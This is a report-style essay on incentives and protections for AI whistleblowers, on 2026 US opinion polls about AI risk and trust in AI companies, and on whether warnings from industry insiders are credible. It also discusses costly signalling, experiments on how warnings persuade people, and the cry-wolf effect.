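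Some evidence suggests that rewards lead more employees to expose fraud. A 2010 study by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and rewards are therefore often available, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. Later research by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that stronger financial incentives under the False Claims Act led to more lawsuits, and that the government joined a larger share of them. If the money had mainly attracted baseless claims, that share should have fallen.

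Protection is harder to study, because a law may not change what happens to people. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied it indirectly and found that workers filed more safety complaints when American states raised unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. So fear of retaliation does keep some people quiet, and reducing its financial cost helps.

It is less clear whether the law protects whistleblowers in practice. After the Enron scandal, Congress protected employees of listed companies who report fraud, through the same Labor Department procedure that Grassley's bill would use. The legal scholar Richard Moberly found that employees won only 3.6 percent of the cases that the department decided at the first stage in the law's first three years. Some of those complaints were surely weak, and others failed on technical grounds such as late filing. Even so, an AI researcher who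 read that figure might doubt that a similar law would protect them.

A reward for AI whistleblowers would be difficult to design. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in large cases, but a company that does something dangerous and legal pays no penalty. Penalties may also be small. Thirty percent of SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would be $300,000, far less than the equity Kokotajlo risked. Congress could pay a fixed sum from public funds instead, but somebody would have to decide what a prevented disaster was worth. A reward would also give sceptics a reason to doubt the person who claimed it.

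Protecting or paying whistleblowers does not guarantee that anyone will act on their reports. EU law has the strongest requirements for follow-up. An authority must normally acknowledge a report within seven days, follow it up, and tell the person what it has done within three months, or six in some cases. The monthly updates under SB 53 come from the employer, not a public authority. None of the four laws imposes these duties on legislators, so members of Congress who received evidence of a danger under Grassley's bill would not have to reply.

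## What polls show about fear of AI and trust in AI companies

Members of Congress have no duty to act on a whistleblower's report, but they have to win elections, so voters' views on AI matter to them. In autumn 2026 polls, majorities of Americans said they were worried about AI, distrusted the companies that make it and wanted them to slow down. Majorities had said much the same before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September.

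### Four polls after the September warnings

Four national polls asked Americans about AI within three weeks of the resignation. Politico commissioned one from Public First, a London research firm, and Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported the results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) presented the network's own poll. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster* covered a third, which Reuters ran with the polling company Ipsos. The fourth was Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives that poll's dates and sample size. News organisations sponsored the first three polls and a university sponsored the fourth, so no sponsor makes AI or campaigns about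 it.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September; 2,064 adults online; ±2.2 points | How great is the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity? | "Almost certain" 17%, "significant" 20%, "moderate" 26% |
| | | Is AI "good enough", so that development should pause to reduce risks, or should it continue for the benefits? | Pause 48%, continue 31% |
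| CBS News | Published 18 September | Will AI models act on their own to harm people? | Most worry that they will |
| | | Should AI development slow down or stop? | Most want to slow it, not stop it |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September; 1,277 adults online; ±3 points | Have AI companies gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society? | 73% worry that they have not |
| | | Is AI having a negative or a positive impact on society? | Negative 39%, positive 11% |
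| | | Would slowing AI development be a good or a bad thing? | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September; 1,202 adults; ±3.5 points | How concerned are you that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival"? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
| | | Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | Harm 53%, good 34% |

The margin of error (±) accounts only for chance in who was sampled, not for the effects of question wording, which are much larger in these polls.

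### The same answers as 63 percent or 37 percent

A journalist could accurately report the answers to Politico's question about AI destroying humanity in three ways. She could write that most Americans think AI could destroy humanity, because 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk. She could also write that most Americans see no significant risk, because only 37 percent answered "significant" or "almost certain". Or she could report that 17 percent think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity.

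The answer "moderate" is hard to interpret because it doesn't correspond to any particular probability. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. One person might call that chance moderate because the event probably won't happen, while another might call it significant because everyone would die. "Moderate" is also an easy answer for someone who has never thought about the question.

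How divided the parties look also depends on which answers are counted. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), which stressed how closely the two sides agreed, reported that 17 percent of Donald Trump's 2024 voters and the same share of Kamala Harris's answered "almost certain". Including those who answered "significant" raises the totals to 34 percent of Trump voters and 43 percent of Harris voters.

ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported an October poll by ABC, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 33 percent of Americans saw a "high risk" that AI would lead to human extinction. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that 27 percent of voters called extinction likely in a poll for The Argument, a magazine. Quinnipiac's 73 percent is so much higher mainly because it asked whether people were concerned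 about the possibility, and people can be concerned about something they don't expect. Roughly a quarter to a third of Americans seem to think extinction is likely or a high risk, and a large majority think it possible enough to worry about.

### What changed after September

Only a question that the same pollster repeats in the same words can show whether opinion has changed. The longest useful series is Quinnipiac's question about whether AI will do more harm than good in daily life. Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that 44 percent expected more harm than good in April 2025. The spring edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported 55 percent in March 2026. In late September the figure was 53 percent. Opinion had therefore worsened well before Coxon resigned, and it did not measurably worsen afterwards.

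In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of people who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March. The three-point rise is no larger than the margin of error of the September poll alone, so it may be due to chance.

A larger Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on 5 October, covered a fear closer to what Coxon had warned about. About 62 percent of registered voters said AI could get out of control and threaten the future of humanity. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, reported that this was similar to the result in August 2025. In May 2023, before almost any AI insider had gone public, 61 percent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023).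 The wording then was a little different, so the comparison is loose.

Some views changed over the year to October. Opposition to letting the US government use AI to choose military targets rose from 49 percent in August 2025 to 57 percent. The war with Iran began in between, which may explain the increase better than anything AI researchers said.

Surveys from earlier in 2026 give a mixed picture of the months before the warnings.

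- Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Gallup, the polling company, published this a week after the resignation, too soon for Coxon to have had much to do with it.
- A separate series by Gallup and Bentley University found that attitudes to AI cooled in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults, according to Gallup (2026).
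- The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, found little movement. In February and March, 42 percent expected AI to affect the country negatively, and in June and July 39 percent did, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Pew found that Americans were much more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 2025). In a May 2026 poll by YouGov and The Economist, 71 percent said AI was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In October, 64 percent said "too fast" in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).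 The pollsters used different samples and questions, so the seven-point difference does not establish that worry fell over the summer.

In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The public seems to have been worried even before the September warnings.

### Which harms people fear

Coxon and his colleagues warned mainly about losing control of AI, but other dangers worry more Americans. In the ABC poll, 73 percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions. Only 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction, though a person may reasonably rate that risk lower than the others and still think it matters more.

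When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52 percent said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent said AI agents harming humanity on their own.

Jobs come up in almost every poll. In June, 53 percent feared that AI could cost them or someone in their household a job, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026). In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 percent of voters called AI a threat to American workers, compared with 73 percent for large companies and 60 percent for illegal immigration. In a Fox News poll described in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026), opinion was most lopsided on privacy, with 63 percent saying AI hurts it and 13 percent saying it helps.

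In Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, 51.9 percent of respondents were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process. This fear ranked third, behind corrupt officials and a new world war, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους των Αμερικανών*. The university did the survey in April, before the Hugging Face break-in.

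### Trust in companies, government and experts

Few Americans trust the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 3 percent had a lot of trust in them and 21 percent had some, while 45 percent had none.

Earlier polls also found widespread distrust, although they come from groups with a stake in the answer. In July 2023, 82 percent of voters said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). YouGov ran that poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours a cautious approach to AI. Demand Progress, a left-leaning campaign group, reported in *National AI Toplines* (2025) that 70 percent of likely voters in November 2025 distrusted AI companies to give safety enough priority, while 12 percent trusted them.

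That same week, TechNet, the trade group that had lobbied on California's SB 53, was running its own *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which found that 55 percent were optimistic that AI tools would have a positive impact on their lives. Both results can be right, because one poll asked about the companies and the other about the tools. The ABC poll, which neither group sponsored, found a similar split, with half of Americans saying AI was good for them personally but 57 percent saying it was bad for society.

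The public rates the government's handling of AI little better than the companies'. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57 percent of registered voters said the Trump administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and 54 percent said the same of Congress. AP-NORC found that 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Much of that disapproval may reflect opinions of Trump in general, since his overall approval was only 38 percent in the November exit poll that CBS News (2026) published. But AP-NORC also found that few people thought either party had an advantage on AI. Smith (2026), in *Poll*, had reported the same result from an NBC News survey in March.

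In December 2025, Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI (*Voters say go slow on AI development*). Twenty-eight percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. Evidently, not everyone who distrusts AI companies wants Congress to take over.

The best evidence on public trust in independent experts comes from a poll by a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which asked who should decide how advanced AI develops. The top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, followed by AI companies. But people may want scientists to decide without believing every scientist who gives a warning.

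Politico's poll came closest to asking whether people believe such warnings. About half of respondents thought AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, and 26 percent thought they say it to make their products seem powerful. The question measured whether people think the leaders are sincere, but not whether people think the warnings are correct. The results may also not apply to a researcher who has resigned and has nothing to sell.

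### A slowdown, safety standards and whistleblower protection

Support for slowing AI development is broad, but support for stopping it depends on the options a poll offers. When Politico offered a choice between pausing and continuing, 48 percent chose a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47 percent wanted companies to slow down, while only 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Some who chose the pause in Politico's poll would probably have preferred a slowdown if it had been an option. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, reported that just under two-thirds supported a pause until developers prove the technology safe.

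In a 2023 poll that Axios published, 72 percent of respondents already wanted to slow AI down, and 8 percent wanted to speed it up.

Safety rules are even more popular. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. This is stronger evidence than the 91 percent who called guardrails important, because the question mentioned a drawback and hardly anyone opposes guardrails in the abstract.

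These polls show limited support for House Speaker Mike Johnson's argument that hasty regulation would make the United States lose the race to China. Asked by Reuters/Ipsos which mattered more, 73 percent chose developing AI safely and responsibly, and 23 percent chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. Mentioning China might have changed some answers, but in the Fox poll, which did mention it, about 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach. Neither question covered what people would give up for safety if China did pull ahead.

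No pollster appears to have published a question on whether the law should protect AI whistleblowers, so supporters of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act can't cite a poll showing that the public agrees with them. People who want independent safety standards might well support such protection.

### Party differences

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans on almost every question. The table compares results from October 2026, except for the last two rows.

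| View | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | Los Angeles Times |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | ABC News |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | ABC News |
| Government should regulate AI more strictly | 80% | 61% | World Journal |
| Development should pause (September; Harris and Trump voters) | 58% | 44% | Blaze Media |
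| Distrust AI companies on safety (November 2025) | 78% | 58% | Demand Progress |

Despite these gaps of 14 to 25 points, the parties don't disagree on everything. Most Republicans want stricter regulation, even though their president called the danger a hoax. They are less pessimistic than Democrats about the technology itself, and 57 percent of Republicans in the ABC poll said AI was good for them personally.

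AP-NORC found more concern about AI among people under 30 than among those over 60, and in the ABC poll 65 percent of people under 30 called AI bad for society. Young people also use AI more, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain their worry.

### Britain and other countries

The comparable British figures are older. In a 2023 survey cited by Axios, 62 percent of British adults wanted laws and regulations on the use of AI. Axios also cited a study by the accounting firm KPMG, published that February, in which 71 percent of people across 17 countries thought AI regulation was necessary.

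Confidence that governments could regulate AI varied much more, from 45 percent in Britain and 49 percent in the United States to 70 percent in India and 86 percent in China, where people may be more reluctant to tell a pollster that they doubt the government. So in 2023 the British and American publics both wanted AI regulated, without much confidence that their governments could do it. These figures predate the warnings of 2026, so they can't show whether those warnings changed anyone's mind in Britain.

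A newer international survey, the AI Monitor by Ipsos (2026), found that 49 percent agreed that AI's benefits to society outweigh its environmental costs.

### How much AI weighs with voters

Voters who hold all these opinions may still vote on other issues. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. While 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, 25 percent thought so and did not name AI, which leaves only about 2 percent who did both. People who thought extinction was likely were barely more likely than other voters to call AI a top issue.

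That is odd if people meant their answers literally. Perhaps many people say extinction is likely without expecting it, or think it is too far off to worry about as much as the rent. Others may think they can do nothing about it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed about the AP-NORC poll, mentioned the film "Terminator" but said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and that he had no control over how AI would develop.

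Echelon Insights (2026) got a similar result that June when it gave voters a list of issues. Only 1 percent put AI first and 4 percent put it first or second, compared with 46 percent for the cost of living. Both polls came before the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, so AI may have ranked higher by the election, but it was still far from the top. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported in October that the economy, health care and the Iran war led voters' priorities.

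### What the exit poll of November 2026 measured

The best evidence that AI mattered in the election is the NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Lau and colleagues wrote that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy". That conclusion assumes that 56 percent is high for this kind of question and that voters were thinking about AI policy when they answered.

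The first is doubtful. Voters could call as many issues a major factor as they liked. In the exit poll results that CBS published, roughly nine in ten said government corruption was a major factor, and roughly nine in ten said the same about the cost of living. When voters had to pick the most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. By that standard, AI and data centres were a common secondary concern.

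It is also unclear what voters thought the question was about. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* described it as covering "AI and data centers". *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) gave the same figures, 23 percent "crucial" and 33 percent "major", but for data centres alone. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) called the subject "AI data centers" and said it was not the most crucial issue. American networks usually share one exit poll, so all three may be describing the same question.

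In the exit poll, 76 percent of voters opposed a new data centre in their community. In May, Jones (2026) had reported in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* that 7 in 10 Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and that 48 percent of all Americans were strongly opposed. Voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

People's reasons for opposing data centers had little to do with losing control of AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by the researchers who ran the survey, reports how 1,000 adults explained their opposition in their own words in August. Environmental damage came up in 28 percent of answers, noise and other effects on quality of life in 15 percent, and utility bills in 10 percent. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry.

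Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, argued that data centres stand for a wider fear of losing jobs to AI as well as anger about energy prices. CBS found some support for this: voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. A data centre is also one of the few parts of the AI industry that people can vote against. But the exit poll groups people who fear losing their jobs to AI with people who fear extinction, even though they want different laws from Congress.

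## Whether people believe warnings that come from AI companies

Many Americans who don't trust AI executives still share their concern about human survival. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 73 percent of respondents were concerned about human survival and 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so at least 47 percent must have given both answers.

AI leaders do not seem to have gained much trust by warning the public. Euronews (2026) reported a CNBC and Generation Lab poll that asked 1,088 people whether they trusted nine AI leaders to act responsibly. Each of the nine was distrusted by a majority. About 75 percent distrusted Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who often talks about catastrophe, and about the same share distrusted Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent company, who seldom does.

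People can distrust someone and still believe his warning. If a used-car dealer says a car's brakes are fine, the buyer learns almost nothing, because a dishonest dealer would say so anyway. If the same dealer says the brakes might fail, she should probably have them checked. The warning makes the car harder to sell, so her distrust gives her little reason to doubt it.

Distrust of AI executives can also add to fear of AI, since a person who thinks they are reckless has more reason to worry about what they build. Many people probably didn't get their fear from executives, since it was already widespread before most insiders went public.

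The comparison with the car dealer fails if a warning helps to sell the product. Several critics of the AI industry think it does.

### The argument that the warnings are marketing

The critics emphasise different things, but their argument has five steps.

1. A technology that could end civilisation must be very powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, joked that it could surely handle some work emails too.
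2. AI companies profit when people believe this. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, pointed to the trillion-dollar stock market flotations that OpenAI and Anthropic hope for. Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, called fear "the ultimate sales pitch". Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, described news coverage of one Anthropic warning as "a lot of free marketing".
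3. The warnings also help the companies with regulators. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compared them to the tobacco companies that answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. In his view, AI companies flood the debate with future risks instead. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made a different charge in 2025, that Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules that would suit it.
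4. The companies give warnings in order to get these benefits. Griffin, in *That terrifying future threat posed by AI?*, called causing panic about AI "a marketing tactic".
5. People should therefore not treat the warnings as evidence of danger.

Not every critic accepts all five. Serazio thinks that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, "intentional or not".

It is hard to dispute that a dangerous technology sounds powerful, but whether the companies profit from that depends on the audience. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment. If the companies believed that fear attracted customers, they would presumably use it in their advertisements.

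Investors are a more plausible audience, but companies can attract them without talking about extinction. Nvidia has probably gained more from the AI boom than any other company, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the New Yorker in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that the critics may have reversed cause and effect, because ChatGPT brought in the money and the faster development that followed made people worry.

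Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) noted that doomsday talk could backfire by encouraging voters to demand regulation. Critics who call the warnings marketing could still be right, since marketing strategies can fail, but this risk makes it an odd strategy to keep up for years.

The claims about regulation are harder to assess because critics accuse the companies of opposite aims. Griffin thought they wanted looser rules, while Sacks objected that Anthropic was encouraging regulation. The Californian cases fit neither account well. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would be odd if it were using fear to obtain regulation. Anthropic supported SB 53, but that law exempts small competitors from its heaviest duties. Still, a large company can afford to comply with complicated rules more easily than a start-up can, so the suspicion is reasonable. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei responded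 to it in August by rejecting as false the choice between regulation that concentrates power and wide distribution of AI. He also acknowledged that the industry had a problem with trust.

The claim that warnings are marketing fits executives better than people who have left. Daniel Kokotajlo was ready to lose most of his family's wealth to criticise OpenAI, and Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic. Coxon kept his OpenAI shares, but there are easier ways to raise their value than accusing the company of gambling with people's lives. OpenAI's old ban on criticism by former staff also counts against the marketing claim, because a company that valued talk of extinction as publicity would have had little reason to silence the people most likely to supply it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* takes the ban as a sign that OpenAI wanted less discussion of harm in general.

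In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He became more cheerful in public as the company grew, and by April 2026 Olson thought Altman and his peers had largely replaced talk of extinction with talk of lost jobs. This shift could mean that he used fear while it helped him raise money and then dropped it, or that he changed his mind.

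Some people treat agreement among insiders as the best reply to the critics. Carson (2026) argued in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* that questions about regulation can hardly wait when researchers from the leading companies and two of their chief executives are giving warnings. Carson runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants such regulation. The agreement is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the executives have similar commercial interests and the researchers have read the same arguments. He also cites the break-in at Hugging Face, which is better evidence because it happened regardless of who profits from discussing it.

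A warning advertises a product's power, and a company can gain from that. Nobody has shown that this is why the companies warn, though it may be true of particular executives. Even if every executive were cynical, AI could still be dangerous, just as fire is dangerous even though smoke detector companies profit from the fear of it. But a selfish motive makes a warning less informative, because the company might have given it even if AI were safe.

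Some listeners discount everything AI companies say. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that almost every version of the companies' message sounds suspicious. If they promise that AI will transform people's lives, users look at today's products and wonder why anyone is excited. If they warn of catastrophe, people ask why they are racing to build the technology. That is a fair question, but a listener who would be just as suspicious of a reassurance can learn nothing from the companies' statements and has to judge the danger from other evidence.

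### How far a costly warning should change someone's mind

A warning is evidence of danger only if people are more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't.

A listener might think there is a 10 percent chance that AI is as dangerous as insiders say. In 1,000 imaginary worlds, AI would then be dangerous in 100 and safe in 900. If a chief executive who enjoys the publicity would give a warning in 60 percent of the dangerous worlds and 40 percent of the safe ones, there would be 60 warnings in dangerous worlds and 360 in safe ones. A listener who hears the warning should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of danger from 10 percent to about 14 percent (60 out of 420).

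Now suppose that a researcher gives up her job and her shares to warn the public. Few people would do that without a strong reason, so assume she does it in 30 percent of the dangerous worlds and only 10 percent of the safe ones. That makes 30 warnings in dangerous worlds and 90 in safe ones, so the listener's estimate should rise to 30 in 120, or 25 percent. The researcher's warning was three times as likely if the danger was real, compared with 1.5 times for the executive's, and this ratio determines how far the listener's estimate should move.

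The starting point also matters, because someone who began at 1 percent would reach only about 3 percent after hearing the researcher. Two people can therefore hear about the same resignation, reason about it equally well and still disagree about whether Congress should act.

If a second researcher reached the same view independently and resigned with the same warning, the first listener's estimate would rise from 25 to 50 percent. It would rise much less if the first researcher had persuaded her. The three Anthropic researchers who publicly backed Coxon had probably seen much of the same evidence, so their support should count for less than three independent warnings.

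Economists call a sacrifice like the researcher's a *costly signal*. In his classic 1973 account, Michael Spence showed that such a signal works only if it is harder to send for people who lack the quality it is supposed to reveal. Giving up shares is a bigger sacrifice for someone who secretly thinks AI is safe and the shares will make her rich than for someone who thinks the world may end before she can spend the money. The sacrifice therefore helps to separate people who believe their own warning from people who are pretending. But a mistaken believer gives up just as much as a correct one, so the sacrifice is much weaker evidence that the warning is true.

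People have made large sacrifices for false beliefs. Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, plainly believed that the world would end on 21 May 2011, and he spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements saying so.

Unlike Fitzpatrick, an AI researcher has worked with the technology she fears. How much this helps depends on her claim. If she says that a model failed a safety test last month, she may know something that hardly anyone outside the company knows. Her advantage over an informed outsider is much smaller if she says that AI could kill everyone by 2030, because she has to guess about future inventions, laws and wars.

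The insiders who warn the public are also an unusual group. AI companies employ thousands of people, some of whom joined because they were already worried about AI, so a few would probably resign in alarm even if the danger were small. Colleagues who saw the same evidence and stayed may have found it less frightening, but they also have well-paid jobs to protect.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

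The marketing argument often includes Kayser-Bril's concern that future risks crowd out present ones. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of this concern in three experiments between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were in Britain and the rest were American.

Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

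The catastrophe headlines made people slightly more worried about catastrophe. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On the third experiment's ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points, which could have been chance after the researchers accounted for the number of things they tested.

Reading about catastrophe did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference was just short of statistical significance after the same correction. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, where participants also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

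These results are good evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make people forget about bias or lost jobs, but they can't show what years of such headlines would do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also points out that the results leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A survey respondent can say she is very worried about every risk, but a Senate committee has time for a limited number of hearings. Kayser-Bril's argument was about regulation, so it may still be right.

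### What kinds of warning persuade people

Reading a short argument seems to change few people's minds about the risk of extinction from AI. In an informal poll, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. Each person then read one of eleven arguments and answered again. In the main round of 500 people, 65 percent gave the same answer, 20 percent gave a higher one and 15 percent gave a lower one. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percent.

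One of the eleven was a control, which argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling. This suggests that many were not reading closely, or that a rating of "compelling" does not measure belief.

The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly, was the least effective at raising people's estimates. It mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5 percent. One reader of the results suggested that this figure may have pulled participants' answers down, because they had started with an average estimate of 24 percent and a median of 11 percent. If that is right, Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent could reassure some of the people it was meant to alarm. The poll can't settle this because it didn't give different groups the same argument with different numbers.

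A longer discussion may have more effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. The median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. But the respondents had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and the survey doesn't show whether the newcomers kept their higher estimates.

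*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) studied which messages about AI would make people act. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans were shown sets of four messages, drawn from a total of 18, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Each person did this fifteen times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about extinction did worst. The researchers, who work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, concluded that campaigners should talk about jobs and children. Their method only ranks messages against one another, so people may have believed the extinction messages but found the others more compelling.

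The closest thing to a test of different sources of warnings comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. In July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

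For the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the break-in at Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard of. The story was much more persuasive and horrified many people. It gave them an example of what had sounded like speculation in July. The comparison is only suggestive, because Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random and changed other things between the rounds, such as adding an open admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction.

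Participants in the July groups supported all six policies in the script, including a "kill switch" and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If the wider public has similar views, politicians may not need to persuade voters that AI could end the world before proposing safety rules.

### The missing experiment on whistleblowers

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people believe an AI whistleblower more than they believe an AI executive. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a fairly similar design, randomly assigning AI experts to read a text by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner or a WIRED journalist. But the texts also made different arguments, and the readers were experts, not members of the public.

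A proper test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show the same warning to several randomly chosen groups and tell one that it came from a chief executive, another that it came from a current employee, and a third that it came from someone who had resigned without any shares. Another group could also see an internal document. The results would show whether a sacrifice makes a warning more believable to the public, as the theory of costly signals predicts, and whether documents matter more than sacrifice.

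In a September poll, Politico asked whether AI leaders who warn of extinction are sincere, but nobody appears to have asked the same about researchers who quit AI companies.

### False alarms

People who remember earlier warnings about AI may wonder why they should listen to new ones. Serazio began his article with rogue AI models and executives calling for a halt, then revealed that he was describing March 2023. An open letter that month, which Musk signed, called for an immediate pause in developing more powerful systems, but the companies didn't pause. Four years earlier, in February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of a language model called GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

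Researchers who study weather warnings call this the cry-wolf effect, and their evidence for it is mixed. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. Expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher in areas where that share was higher by a typical amount. In 1996, officials on the South Carolina coast ordered evacuations for two hurricanes that came ashore in North Carolina instead. But the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the first false alarm had little influence on whether residents left the second time.

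In a laboratory study from 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people use forecasts to decide when to salt a town's roads against ice. False alarms made them somewhat less likely to follow advice, but they made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of freezing. This is a reason for insiders to include probabilities in their warnings. However, nobody can check an estimate of the probability of human extinction against past outcomes, as forecasters can with the probability of freezing.

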